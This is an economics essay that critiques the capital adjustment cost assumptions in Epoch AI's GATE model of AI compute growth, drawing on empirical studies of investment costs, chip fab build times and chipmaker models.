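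GATE sets the timescale to 2 years by default, with a range of 1 to 4 years (half to double the default). The default is based on VerWey's finding that fabs took between 1.6 and 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. GATE infers that fab capacity can be expanded substantially in just under two years without extreme adjustment costs.

GATE also mentions the same build times when it argues that χ should be above 2, but build times alone can't determine both parameters. If fabs take two years to build, that might justify a timescale of about 2 on some reading of a, but we can't infer from it how much more a chipmaker would pay to have the fab in one year.

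Ordinary capital has a default timescale of 1 year and a range of 0.5 to 2, for which GATE cites Groth's statistical estimates from British data. At an addition rate of 1, the difference in exponent between ordinary capital and compute raises costs more than the difference in timescale. The last unit of ordinary capital costs twice its normal price. Raising only the timescale to 2 years would make it cost 3 times the normal price, and raising only the exponent to 4 would make it cost 8 times. Raising both gives 27 times, the multiple that GATE uses for compute.

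The ranges leave much uncertain. The next table shows the cost multiple at an addition rate of 1 for parameter values that users of the model can select.

| Timescale a | χ = 3 | χ = 4 | χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 years | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 4 years | 25 | 125 | 625 |

Within GATE's range of reasonable parameter values, the price of the last chip in a year of very fast growth could be anywhere from 4 to 625 times normal. At an addition rate of 0.1, the range is only about 1.2 to 3.8 times normal.

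Golub asked for more explanation of the model's functional forms, perhaps most of all for the capital adjustment costs. In his review, he calls the assumptions about these costs controversial, but adds that macroeconomic modelling has to start somewhere and that a written-down formula at least gives people something to argue about. That seems right, because leaving out adjustment costs means choosing χ = 1, which is harder to defend than χ = 4 and much easier to overlook.

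Epoch AI likewise presents the results as forecasts conditional on the chosen specification and parameter values. It also warns that the solver can fail for some settings, and suggests changing a parameter slightly to see whether an odd result moves a lot. This check needs care with the exponent χ, because raising it from 4 to 4.5 increases the cost multiple at an addition rate of 1 from 27 to 47. A large jump in the output may therefore be correct rather than a sign that the solver failed.

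### The claim that 70% of the investment is lost

GATE's parameter descriptions include an example to help users pick a timescale. With a timescale of 1 year and quadratic costs, investing at a rate of 100% of the current stock per year supposedly loses around 70% of the investment to adjustment costs. The parameter tables give this example for both ordinary capital and compute, and Epoch AI's online documentation repeats it for ordinary capital.

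If "investing at a rate of 100%" means spending an amount equal to the value of the stock, the formula gives x + x²/2 = 1, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.73. About 73% of the money becomes new capital and 27% is lost. If it means installing new capital equal to the whole stock, x is 1, spending is 1.5 times the value of the stock, and a third of that spending is lost. Neither reading gives a 70% loss. The most likely explanation is that somebody computed the 73% correctly and then described the share installed as the share lost.

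The slip doesn't affect GATE's simulations, which use the formula, but it could mislead a user who sets the timescale *a* from the description. Such a user would conclude that a timescale of 1 year implies very high adjustment costs, and might lower it. Under quadratic costs, *a* would have to be about 15.6 years for 70% of the investment to be lost, which is far outside the permitted range.

The loss is larger for compute because the exponent is higher. With a timescale of 1 year and χ = 4, spending an amount equal to the value of the stock in a year gives an addition rate of 0.50, so half the money is lost. At GATE's default timescale for chips, 2 years, the addition rate is 0.37 and the loss is 63%. This is close to the 70% figure, but only by coincidence.

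## Costs of enlarging the stock and costs of enlarging production

GATE's formula compares the chips added in a year with the existing stock. But once the industry has enough fabs to make a given number of chips a year, it can keep making that number without rushing. Rushing adds cost only when the industry tries to raise its yearly output. The distinction matters because the stock keeps growing for years after output levels off.

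### The two formulas

Economists call a cost that depends on investment relative to the existing stock a capital adjustment cost. *Equilibrium Defaultable Corporate Debt and Investment* (2022) gives the popular quadratic version:

adjustment cost = ½ψ × (i / k)² × k

Here k is the capital stock, i is gross investment, and ψ (psi) sets how costly it is to expand quickly. If ψ equals the timescale a, this is the adjustment cost in GATE's formula for ordinary capital. GATE's formula for chips uses the same comparison with a steeper curve.

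An investment adjustment cost depends on how much investment has changed since the period before. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Evans (2005), in *Nominal Rigidities and the Dynamic Effects of a Shock to Monetary Policy*, built one into a model of the American economy:

next period's k = (1 − δ) × k + (1 − S(i / i_last)) × i

The symbol δ is the depreciation rate, i_last is the previous period's investment, and S is the share of investment lost to adjustment. S is zero whenever investment is the same as in the previous period, however large it is. *How much inflation can fiscal policy create?* (2024) uses S = (φ/2) × (i / i_last − 1)², where φ (phi) sets how costly a change in investment is. In the capital formula, the cost depends instead on how fast the capital stock changes.

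The investment formula also makes expectations matter more. Adjustment costs depend on how much investment changes from the previous year, so a firm that expects to keep expanding can lower next year's costs by investing more now. In the model of Christiano and colleagues, a temporary 1% rise in the price of installed capital raises investment by only 0.4%, while a permanent one raises it by 55%. The model's linear approximation is less reliable for a change as large as 55%, but a stronger response to permanent changes makes sense for chipmakers, who won't build a fab for one good year.

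### Which formula fits better

Christiano and colleagues tested both formulas against the American economy's response to unexpected changes in monetary policy between 1965 and 1995. Investment rose gradually after interest rates fell and peaked after about a year and a half, a pattern the investment formula reproduced. With the capital formula, investment rose far less overall, peaked almost immediately and fell back quickly.

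Data on single industries support the investment formula less well. Groth and Khan (2010), in *Investment Adjustment Costs*, estimated it for 18 American manufacturing industries from 1949 to 2000 and found small costs. A 1% rise in the value of installed capital raised an industry's investment by about 15% on average, eight times the largest estimate from economy-wide data. Combining the industries roughly halved the response, so aggregation may explain part of the gap. Slow planning may explain some of the rest, and Lucca (2007) derived similar behaviour from construction delays.

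Groth and Khan therefore give a reason to doubt that changing investment is generally costly. They say less about a worldwide rush for chips, because their main estimates cover internal adjustment costs, while much of the cost of that rush is external. *GATE* cites their estimates to support its timescale for ordinary capital, although their parameter measures the cost of changing investment from one year to the next, not a number of years.

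### One expansion under both approaches

Suppose the world has 100 units of chips, loses 30% of them a year and makes 30 new ones, so the stock is constant. New fabs then double output to 60 a year, where it stays. The stock grows to 130, 151 and 166 over the next three years and approaches 200, the level at which annual losses would equal output.

The table uses GATE's default values, a = 2 years and χ = 4. The premium is spending above the ordinary price of 1 per unit of chips.

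| Year | Stock at start | Chips added | Addition rate x | Cost multiple m | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the expansion | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 4.1 | 39 |
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 10.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 130 | 60 | 0.46 | 7.1 | 146 |
| 3 | 151 | 60 | 0.40 | 5.8 | 117 |
| 4 | 166 | 60 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 102 |
| Long run | 200 | 60 | 0.30 | 4.1 | 79 |

The industry rushes to expand only in year 1, yet under GATE's formula the world pays a premium every year. It paid one before the expansion, when nothing was changing, and afterwards it pays twice as much forever, just to replace worn-out chips.

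A two-layer model would treat fabs and chips separately. Firms would pay an adjustment cost for adding fab capacity, and the fabs could make chips at the ordinary price up to their capacity. Suppose the capacity to make one unit of chips a year normally costs 1 (an invented figure), that fabs don't wear out, and that GATE's curve applies to fabs. Expanding capacity from 30 to 60 in one year is an addition rate of 1, so the last unit of capacity costs 27 times the normal price and the average unit 10 times. The new capacity costs 300 instead of 30, a premium of 270.

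In the two-layer model, the premium is 270 in year 1 and zero in every later year. GATE's formula gives a lower premium in year 1, but by the end of year 2 its total premium is higher, at 366. The 270 depends on the invented price of fabs and would halve if they cost half as much, but the zeros don't depend on that price. If the industry spreads the expansion evenly over two years, the two-layer premium falls to about 62, as a cost of speed should when expansion is slower.

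GATE's formula also does not depend on last year's output. With a stock of 100, adding 60 units gives a cost multiple of 10.6 whether the industry made 55 units the year before or 5. In the two-layer model, raising annual output from 55 to 60 units increases the cost of the last unit of fab capacity by about two-thirds, while raising it from 5 to 60 multiplies that cost by more than 12,000, so nobody would expand that fast.

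The investment formula gives much the same pattern without any fabs in the model. With φ = 0.4 (also invented), doubling spending from 30 to 60 wastes a fifth of the 60, so the world gets 48 units of chips in the first year. From the second year on, spending of 60 buys 60 units.

Some economic models have a separate industry that makes capital goods. In *Central Bank Digital Currency* (2025), competitive producers sell new capital and incur a cost when they change their rate of production. Once production is steady, the price of capital returns to its normal level. The model also assumes that these producers refurbish worn-out capital every period, at no premium when the economy is steady.

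### Why depreciation matters so much for chips

For ordinary capital, the permanent premium is small. *GATE* assumes that this capital wears out at 6.5% a year, and with the default timescale of 1 year, the last unit of replacement capital costs 6.5% more than normal. For chips, the depreciation rate, the timescale and the exponent are all higher, and together they raise the premium to 310%.

The size of this premium depends on how long chips last, and the evidence on that is thin. *GATE* bases its 30% depreciation rate on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Dividing 1 by 2.8 gives 36%, which would raise the multiple for replacement chips from 4.1 to 5.0. Some chips that Titan's operators installed in 2017 lasted longer, often more than three years. At 20% depreciation, the multiple would be 2.7. If chips fail faster, a stock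 of them should cost more to maintain because the owner has to buy more replacements, but each replacement shouldn't also cost more when the fabs that supply them are already running.

The obvious fix is to base the cost on net growth. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) uses the cost (κ/2) × k × g², where g is the growth rate of the stock and κ (kappa) corresponds to ψ. When the stock is constant, g is zero and so is the cost. If GATE's curve used net growth in the example, the cost multiple would be 4.1 in year 1, 2.3 in year 2 and 1.7 in year 3, before falling towards 1. This removes the permanent premium, but a temporary premium remains for several years after the last fab has opened.

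Even a two-layer model needs this correction, because fabs wear out too. If a tenth of fab capacity needs replacing each year and the adjustment cost applies to gross additions, the last unit of replacement capacity always costs 1.7 times the normal price. The error is smaller than for chips only because fabs last longer.

### What the price of an H100 already includes

*GATE* bases its starting value for hardware efficiency, H, on the price of an H100 during the boom, which it gives as about $30,000 in one place and $40,000 in another. Either price gives an efficiency that rounds to 10¹⁸ calculations per year per dollar. If rushing production raises prices as steeply as *GATE* assumes, the H100 price must already include a large premium.

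Under the formula, H100s would cost 4.1 times their ordinary price even in a year of no growth if every buyer paid the cost of the last unit. A market price of $30,000 would then imply an ordinary price of about $7,300. GATE instead treats $30,000 as the ordinary price, which implies a market price of about $123,000 in a year of no growth. A planner who paid the true cost of each unit would still pay an average of $69,000.

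GATE's starting values make the mismatch worse. Its default spending on compute in the first year is $200 billion, based on the major AI firms' spending in 2024. It starts with 10²⁸ calculations a year of compute available to run AI, which is a tenth of one estimate of the world's total, because much of that total isn't free for AI. If the formula uses this figure as its starting stock, the cost multiple in the first year is about 45, and the last H100 costs $1.4 million. The two larger estimates of the world's stock that *GATE* cites, 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹, give multiples of about 8 and 4, and even the lower multiple implies a price of $120,000.

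Some of the errors in H offset one another. H leaves out the cooling, power and networking that an H100 needs, which *GATE* lists as extra costs. Chips account for more than half of the capital cost of an AI data centre, on the industry's own estimate, so including the rest would less than double the price. But H also counts some research twice, because the price of an H100 helps to fund Nvidia's research and *GATE*'s planner pays for hardware research separately.

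The observed price therefore shows that GATE's ordinary price and its curve are inconsistent, but not whether the ordinary price is too high or the curve is too steep at low speeds. Dividing the ordinary price by 4.1 would be equivalent to nearly six years of hardware progress at GATE's starting rate of 27.5% a year.

### Whether constant expansion rescues GATE's formula

A single formula has the advantage of keeping the model small. To simulate 80 years, *GATE* optimises five decisions a year over 160 years, or 800 numbers. Investment in fabs would be a sixth decision, for a total of 960. That seems manageable, although the solver would also have to handle years when some fabs stand idle. The investment formula would need no new decision, only a record of last year's purchases. Tractability is therefore a better reason to start with GATE's formula than to keep it.

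A better defence is that AI in GATE can become so valuable that the planner wants more compute every year, and so would be expanding fabs all the time. When the stock grows at a steady rate, chip output and fab capacity must grow at the same rate. The addition rate x is then always 0.3 above the growth rate of fabs, so a formula based on x might be a fair stand-in for one based on fabs.

The next table applies GATE's curve to both to test this. The last column accounts for hardware improving by 27.5% a year and assumes that fabs can make the better chips at the same rate and price as the old ones. Fab wear is again left out.

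| Yearly growth of compute stock | Cost multiple on chips (GATE) | Cost multiple on fabs, no hardware progress | Cost multiple on fabs, with hardware progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 27.5% | 9.9 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 50% | 17.6 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 46.7 | 27 | 9.8 |
| 200% | 175.6 | 125 | 51 |

Without hardware progress, the defence works fairly well when the stock grows fast. GATE's multiple is four times the fab multiple when the stock is constant, but only 1.4 times when the stock triples every year. With hardware progress, it mostly fails. If the stock grows by 27.5% a year, the world needs no new fabs, yet GATE's formula makes the last chip cost ten times the ordinary price. Even when the stock doubles every year, GATE's multiple is nearly five times the fab multiple.

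The table also makes GATE look better than it should, because the fab multiples apply only to the part of a chip's cost that pays for fab capacity, while GATE's multiple applies to the whole price. But new generations of chips often need new tools, as Bajarin's figures on reuse suggest. If so, fabs can't deliver the 27.5% for free, and the right answer lies somewhere between the last two columns.

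Expansion is also not constant at the start and end of a boom. At the start, output has to jump, and GATE's formula understates the cost. Doubling output in the earlier example raises GATE's cost multiple from 4.1 to 10.6, a factor of 2.6, while the fab multiple rises from 1 to 27. When growth slows, the premium should disappear, but in GATE the multiple stays at 4.1 as long as chips wear out.

Changing the timescale, *a*, can't correct both errors. Cutting it from 2 years to 1 lowers the multiple for replacement chips from 4.1 to 2.2, but it also lowers the multiple at an addition rate of 1 from 27 to 8, which makes a sudden jump in output even cheaper.

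## How adjustment costs are estimated, and what they show about curvature

Company accounts show what a firm spent on a factory but not what the same factory would have cost if built more slowly, so economists infer adjustment costs from firms' behaviour. If a firm responds to a good opportunity by investing a little each year for many years, it presumably finds it expensive to invest a lot at once. Economists use two methods to estimate adjustment costs from this behaviour. Most studies that use them fix the shape of the cost curve before looking at the data, so they are of limited use to a modeller choosing between χ = 2 and χ = 4.

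### Reading the cost from the stock market

The older method uses Tobin's q, the market value of a firm's capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If a firm's factories would cost $10 billion to replace and investors value them at $13 billion, its q is 1.3.

Each extra dollar of capital is then worth $1.30 to the owners, so the firm gains by adding capital until the last dollar's worth costs $1.30 to install. Going faster raises that cost, and the firm settles on the speed at which the cost multiple, m, equals q. With quadratic costs, m is 1 + ax, which gives

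x = (q − 1) / a

If a is 3 years, this firm adds 10% to its capital in a year. A researcher with data on many firms can plot x against q, fit a straight line and estimate a as the reciprocal of its slope.

The firm's decision depends on the value of one more unit of capital, but share prices reflect the average value of all its capital. In 1982 the economist Fumio Hayashi showed that the two are equal when the firm is too small to influence prices and both production and installation have constant returns to scale, meaning that a firm twice as large that invests twice as much has twice the output and twice the costs. GATE's formula meets the installation condition whatever the value of χ. TSMC doesn't meet the condition on prices, because it has few rivals, and investors also pay for its market position and know-how. It could have a high q and invest moderately for years even if investing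 faster added no cost, and the method would then wrongly estimate a high adjustment cost.

Share prices also move for reasons that have little to do with the return on a new machine. If half of the variation in measured q is noise, the fitted line is half as steep as it should be, and the estimate of *a* is twice as large as it should be. In the Bank of England working paper *Estimating UK capital adjustment costs*, Groth (2005) repeats a common criticism that the q method gives unreasonably high adjustment costs, partly because share prices are much more volatile than investment. Lawrence Summers estimated in 1981 that, 20 years after a change in the rate of return, firms would have made only half of their adjustment to it.

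Timing causes another problem. The economist Tsoukalas points out in a paper on projects that take time to build that, in the theory, a firm's market value and its investment respond at the same moment. But a chipmaker's shares can jump on the day it wins a large customer, while its spending on the new fab is spread over the following years. The link between q and investment in any one year then looks weak, and the method again gives a high estimate of the cost of investing quickly.

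The q method mainly measures adjustment costs inside the firm and mostly misses external ones. If machine makers charge more in a boom, the replacement cost of capital rises too, so the denominator of q already includes the increase.

Despite these faults, the method can in principle test the exponent. For other values of χ, setting m equal to q gives

x = (q^(1/(χ−1)) − 1) / a

This is a straight line only when χ is 2. With χ = 4 and a = 2 years, a firm adds 13% a year when q is 2 and 50% when q is 8, so the response flattens as q rises. Steven Barnett and Plutarchos Sakellaris tested for a bend in American company data in 1998. They let the response of investment change when q crossed certain thresholds and found that a single straight line didn't fit the data. That is evidence against purely quadratic costs, but it doesn't establish which exponent is right. Fixed costs can bend the line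 at low q, because firms may not invest until the gain covers them. At high q, the bend can come from noise, because an extremely high q is more likely than a moderate one to reflect an overpriced share.

### Reading the cost from the timing of investment

The other method starts from a firm's choice to buy a machine this year or wait until next year, and it doesn't need share prices. If the firm has planned well, it can't gain by moving the purchase of one machine from one year to the other. Economists call this condition the Euler equation.

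Suppose a firm buys one more unit of capital now. It pays m times the ordinary price, with m at this year's value, and forgoes interest at a rate r on the money. Over the next year the unit earns or saves the firm an amount v. A fraction δ of it wears out, and the rest lets the firm buy that much less next year, at next year's m. With a constant ordinary price of 1 and quadratic costs, the two sides balance when

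v − (r + δ) = a × ((1 + r) × x_now − (1 − δ) × x_next)

The left side is the return on the last unit of capital minus its user cost, which is what the firm would pay each year to use that unit if adding capital quickly cost nothing extra. The right side depends on how much faster the firm is adding capital now than it will next year. With r at 5% and δ at 10%, the user cost is 15%. Suppose the firm adds 20% this year and 10% next year. The bracket is 0.21 − 0.09, or 0.12. If the last unit earns 21%, the gap is 6 percentage points and a is half a year. If it earned 27%, a would be a full year, because only a higher cost of adding capital quickly would explain why the firm hadn't bought more of such profitable capital.

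This method requires a correct description of the firm's production, since v is an estimate, and forecasting errors that are unrelated to anything firms knew when they invested. It also assumes that firms can change their investment by small amounts every year, which is doubtful for a chipmaker. The method takes the price of machines from the data, so like the q method it captures costs inside the firm.

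Another difficulty is that some causes of investment don't appear in the data. A chipmaker that discovers a better process, for example, will earn more from each machine and also buy more machines. Researchers deal with this by using instruments, which are outside events that change investment without being caused by conditions in the industry. In a 2004 study, Robert Hall used oil-price shocks and changes in American defence spending. Groth and Khan, who later reused his data, list the shock years as 1956, 1974, 1979 and 1990.

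Hall found small capital adjustment costs, but he assumed they were quadratic, so his result does not test the exponent. Groth notes that Hall's instruments, especially the defence one, were only weakly correlated with what he wanted to explain, and that some of his estimates were imprecise. Hall's study is therefore better evidence against very high internal costs than for any particular low figure.

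### British industries

Groth, whose British estimates GATE cites for ordinary capital, uses data on 34 industries from 1970 to 2000, but excludes a few, such as farming and coal, when she estimates the model. Her instruments are the oil price and a measure of demand from the rest of the economy, built separately for each industry. Because planning and installation take time, she uses values from two years earlier.

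In her model, adjustment raises an industry's costs by a proportion that depends on

(β / 2) × (I / K − θ)²

where I is investment, K is capital and β measures how costly adjustment is. The exponent is 2 by assumption. Groth defends the convex shape with plant-level research suggesting that fixed costs have little effect on industry totals, but that research is a reason to prefer a convex curve to a lumpy one, and a curve with an exponent of 4 is convex too.

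The other parameter, θ, bears on whether adjustment costs should apply to gross or net additions. If θ equals the depreciation rate, a firm that only replaces worn-out capital pays no adjustment costs. If θ is zero, as in GATE, the firm pays them on replacements too. Groth estimated θ in one version of the model and couldn't rule out zero. She argues that firms rarely replace machines like for like, so even replacement disrupts work. But her estimate was positive, and she warns that this version was sensitive to the calculation's starting values, so it gives only weak support for using gross additions. Her estimate also concerns buyers' difficulty absorbing new machines, whereas GATE's premium on replacement chips is supposed to come from the difficulty of making them.

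The estimated adjustment costs for traditional capital, such as buildings and machinery, are clearly above zero. A 1% rise in investment lowers value added (output minus purchased materials) by about 0.055%. When the cost of using capital changes, the capital stock closes 28% of the remaining gap to its new level each year, so it closes half the gap in about two years and nearly all of it in twelve. Most alternative versions of the model gave larger adjustment costs, including one that fitted better but failed a standard check on whether its instruments were valid.

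Groth (2008), in *Quantifying UK Capital Adjustment Costs*, the published version of this work, puts the effect on value added at 0.05% and reports that a 1% rise in Tobin's q raises investment by 2.5%, an elasticity of 2.5. Most of Groth's industries added 10–15% a year to their traditional capital. At 12.5%, GATE's quadratic formula implies an elasticity of 9 with a timescale of 1 year and 5 with 2 years, the longest it permits. An elasticity of 2.5 would need a timescale of roughly 3 to 5 years, depending on how one defines the elasticity. This rough conversion suggests that GATE makes ordinary capital cheaper to expand than its own source implies.

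Computers, software and telecommunications equipment are the part of Groth's data closest to AI chips. British industries added about 50% a year to their stock of this equipment, far faster than for any other asset, yet the estimated adjustment cost was small and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. On its face, this is strong evidence against a steep curve, since GATE's chip formula makes the last unit cost eight times the ordinary price at that rate.

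Groth found the result surprising. She cites American research by Sung-Bae Mun that put the internal cost of a dollar's worth of computers at 35 to 60 cents, against about 9 cents for other capital. She suspects poor measurement may be to blame, because Britain had no published industry figures on this kind of investment before 1989, and researchers assumed that each industry's share had been the same in earlier years. Even with perfect data, the result would concern only the cost of installing computers in British offices and factories. Britain was one buyer among many in a world market, so its purchases couldn't show what happens when the whole world tries to buy more chips than the fabs can make.

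### American industries and the cost of changing investment

Groth and Khan used Hall's data and instruments to estimate the cost of changing investment and found it to be small on average. However, the key coefficient has the expected sign in 16 of the 18 industries but is statistically significant in only five. The elasticities, which measure how strongly investment responds to the value of installed capital, range from 1.1 to 37.7. The elasticity for electrical equipment, the group that includes American chipmakers, is 18.9, but the coefficient behind it is smaller than its margin of error.

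In the 2007 version of their study, Groth and Khan estimated the relative weights of a cost of changing investment and a cost of enlarging the capital stock. The weight on the cost of changing investment was close to zero in every industry. This only weakly supports GATE's choice of formula, because the study covers costs within each industry but not at its suppliers.

One method of estimating adjustment costs doesn't assume an exponent, but it still can't measure curvature. It requires only that the cost is zero when investment is steady and rises when investment changes. It then simplifies the model by treating every change as a small departure from the steady state, where only the slope of the marginal cost matters. Two cost functions that agree near the steady state but differ greatly further away would give identical results.

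### Factories that wait and then jump

Industry totals don't show how unevenly individual plants invest. In *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs* (2006), Russell Cooper and John Haltiwanger studied about 7,000 large American manufacturing plants from 1972 to 1988. In an average year, about 8% of the plants invested almost nothing, and about 18% added more than a fifth to their capital. Convex costs alone don't produce that pattern, because a plant should spread out its investment if investing faster costs more per unit.

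Cooper and Haltiwanger simulated a plant that faces several kinds of adjustment cost and searched for the values that made it behave like real plants. The best match combined a quadratic cost with costs that don't depend smoothly on the amount of investment, such as the disruption of stopping a line. They found that convex costs alone aren't enough, but they set the exponent of the convex part at 2 and didn't test other values.

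Fixed costs could make an industry's response to a boom stronger than a smooth curve predicts. Suppose 100 plants each wait until an expansion is worth the disruption. A modest rise in demand may lead 5 of them to expand, while a rise twice as large may lead 20 to do so. Investment would then grow more than in proportion to the incentive, which over that range looks like an exponent below 2. Once most plants have expanded, this effect fades and limits on crews and machines become the main constraint. Measuring the response only early in such a boom would therefore suggest a flatter curve than measuring it only at the end.

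### Why slow growth hides the curvature

Ordinary industries add perhaps 10% a year to their capital, but GATE requires an estimate of the cost of adding 100%. When capital grows slowly, the cost multiple depends almost entirely on the product (χ − 1)a, so data from years of slow growth are of little use for distinguishing GATE's chip settings from quadratic costs with a timescale of 6 years.

Better data from the same slow years would hardly help to measure the curvature. Between addition rates of 10% and 15%, GATE's chip curve rises from 1.73 to 2.20 times the ordinary price, and a straight line can match it to within 0.5% of that price. A researcher would have to measure the cost of the last unit more accurately than that to detect the bend. The predictions of Groth's main equation for aggregate capital have a correlation of only 0.28 with the actual figures.

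The published elasticity has the same problem. Even if Groth's figure of 2.5 is exactly right at an addition rate of 12.5%, each exponent has a timescale that reproduces it. The table shows what the resulting curves imply at other addition rates.

| Addition rate x (per year) | m with χ = 2, a = 5.3 years | m with χ = 3, a = 2 years | m with χ = 4, a = 1.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.27 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
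| 12.5% | 1.67 | 1.56 | 1.54 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| 50% | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 6.3 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 200% | 12 | 25 | 41 |

The three curves almost coincide up to 25% a year, a faster rate than most of Groth's industries reached with traditional capital. At 200% the highest multiple is more than three times the lowest. The differences in the lower rows come entirely from the choice of exponent, which the data don't determine. The table also shows why a modeller shouldn't take a timescale from one study and an exponent from another. A study that assumes χ = 2 will report a long timescale, because a alone has to account for all the observed reluctance to invest. Combining 5.3 years with χ = 4 would make the last unit cost about 250 times the ordinary price at an addition rate of 100%.

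Estimates for ordinary industries therefore can't confirm or refute GATE's exponent for chips. They could at best support a value for (χ − 1)a, and only for industries whose internal costs resemble those of chipmaking. Estimating the exponent requires data from episodes in which an industry expanded very fast.

### Estimated models of chipmakers

Two groups of economists have recently fitted models to chip industry data, which should be more relevant than averages for British or American manufacturing. Both groups leave out the extra cost of expanding faster.

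In *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, Miao (2024) models the competition among five contract chipmakers, including TSMC and Samsung, to develop each new generation of chips. The data include quarterly figures on firms' capacity, shipments and revenue since the early 2000s, and SEMI's records of individual fabs from 2015. In the model, research takes time and may fail. Each quarter, a firm also chooses how much capacity to install. It can use that capacity immediately, but only for that quarter.

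In Miao's model, a unit of capacity costs a base price that rises by 25.8% with each generation, adjusted for the location, the firm's efficiency and any subsidy. The cost doesn't depend on how much capacity the firm installs or how much it already had, which corresponds to χ = 1 in GATE. Miao made this assumption because tracking every firm's capacity in every generation would have made the model too large to solve, and acknowledges that it may understate the effects of temporary policies.

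The assumption that any firm can expand at once may also have affected the estimates. Miao infers efficiency from market shares and finds that TSMC's rivals have unit costs 1.57 times as high as TSMC's. Under that assumption, a firm that stays small must be inefficient. If some rivals stayed small because expanding quickly was expensive, part of the estimated gap in unit costs is an adjustment cost.

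Miao tests how the cost of a unit of fab capacity varies within a generation, using 107 observations. There is no detectable trend over time, so the rising price of fabs seems to come from the move to newer generations. Doubling a fab's size lowers the unit cost by about 10% in the simplest version of the test, but the effect is only weakly significant and shrinks after controlling for the firm or the country. Neither result measures the cost of building faster, because a steady time trend would miss a price that jumped during a boom and fell back afterwards, and the size of a fab is different from the pace at which the industry is building.

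Zhuo and Tiew, in *Industrial Policy, Location Choice, and Firm Performance in High-Tech Manufacturing*, ask what TSMC would have lost by putting one of its Taiwanese fabs in the United States. They combine 11,927 wafer orders from 2003 to 2015 with SEMI's quarterly records of fabs worldwide from 1995 to 2015. In their model, chipmakers with the right technology bid for each order. They take each firm's quarterly capacity from the SEMI records. Firms don't choose how much to build, so the model needs neither an adjustment cost nor a build time. They estimate that a 1% increase in a firm's capacity lowers the cost of production by about 0.04%, but this is the cost of processing wafers in existing fabs, so it isn't evidence on the curvature of adjustment costs.

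Zhuo and Tiew train a neural network, a flexible statistical model, to predict a project's building cost from facts such as its owner, location, capacity and technology. It estimates that TSMC invested $6.7 billion in the fab, close to the true $6.6 billion, and that the American version would have cost $1.2 billion more. The network has no parameter that corresponds to χ or a, so it can reproduce the cost of a project built at the usual pace without showing what a faster one would have cost.

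Their records might nevertheless allow a direct test, comparing the cost per wafer of capacity in quick and slow projects of the same generation. They cover 1,185 investment projects and include the money spent, the capacity gained and the time taken. The average project took about nine quarters and added 12,857 wafers a month, more than half the capacity of the average fab, so investment in this industry is as lumpy as Cooper and Haltiwanger's results would suggest.

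Simply comparing the costs of fast and slow projects would probably mislead, because firms don't choose their pace at random. A third of the projects expanded an existing fab and about a quarter built a new one. Expansion is usually quicker and cheaper, so speed would appear to save money. The researcher would have to compare projects of the same type and find an outside event, like Hall's oil shocks, that made some chipmakers hurry for reasons unrelated to their costs. A worldwide surge in demand for one kind of chip might work, though it would also raise the price of machines for every project under way, hurried or not.

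## Build time and the price of speed

No study has measured how steeply costs rise when chipmakers expand faster, so GATE bases its adjustment timescale on the roughly two years it takes to build a fab, which is easier to observe. This approach works only if a long build time makes fast growth expensive, which is not always the case.

### Two imaginary industries

In a hypothetical "delay industry", every fab takes exactly two years to build, whatever anyone pays, and costs the same however many others are under way. In a hypothetical "premium industry", a firm can have a fab at once, but the price rises with the speed at which the whole industry adds capacity, following GATE's curve for chips. To keep the arithmetic simple, fabs in both industries last forever.

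Suppose an industry with a build delay wants to grow by 50% a year. To open new capacity in year 3, it has to start building in year 1.

| Year | Capacity at start | Capacity opened | Capacity started |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 113 |
| 2 | 150 | 75 | 169 |
| 3 | 225 | 113 | 253 |
| 4 | 338 | 169 | 380 |

The industry starts 50% more fabs each year and could do so indefinitely. A firm that borrows the full price of a fab at 10% interest owes 21% more by the time the fab opens. It would owe the same amount if nobody else were building, so the wait raises the ordinary price but leaves the cost multiple, m, at 1 for every speed. In the premium industry nobody waits, but at 50% growth the last unit of capacity costs eight times the ordinary price every year.

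The two industries also respond differently if customers suddenly want twice as much capacity. For two years, the delay industry can add only the capacity it has already started, and the owners of existing fabs collect a scarcity rent. After that, the industry can deliver all the extra capacity at the ordinary price. The premium industry can start adding capacity the same day, but it spreads the expansion over several years because doubling within a year would cost about ten times the ordinary price. No values of χ and a make GATE's curve match the delay industry, where the supply elasticity is zero for two years and unlimited afterwards.

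### From construction time to a timescale

*GATE* bases its timescale, a, of 2 years on VerWey's sample of 635 fab projects. This timescale implies that costs become significant at an addition rate of 50% a year. The same data from the delay industry would also give a timescale of 2 years, although speed costs nothing extra in that industry and the right value of a is zero. In the premium industry, a researcher would record a build time of zero, although a is 2 years.

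The best defence of GATE's step is that there is a limit to how much capacity an industry can have under construction at once. At 50% growth, the delay industry has 125 units of capacity under construction for every 100 in operation. If fabs took ten years to build, it would need 57 times its operating capacity under construction, and no real industry has the crews and engineers for that.

Slower construction does mean slower growth if capacity under construction can never exceed capacity in operation. With a two-year build time, the industry can then double every two years, or grow by 41% a year, which is close to GATE's 50%. With a four-year build time, it can grow by only 19% a year.

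The result also depends just as much on the limit. If the industry can add only a quarter of its existing capacity at a time, a two-year build time allows growth of 12% a year, and *a* would be about 8 years on GATE's reading. If it can add twice its existing capacity, growth reaches 73% a year and *a* falls to about 1.4 years. We can't infer that limit from construction times. A fixed limit is also a hard cap rather than a cost that rises with speed, so it doesn't support any particular exponent.

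Investors' caution can have a similar effect. The delay industry grows at 50% only because it starts each batch of fabs before the previous batch has earned anything. If it waited to see how each batch sold, and each batch added 50%, it would grow by about 22% a year. Epoch AI similarly argues in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, that investors won't commit hundreds of billions of dollars before they have seen some returns, and that larger projects take longer to deliver them. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 2.2 times a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

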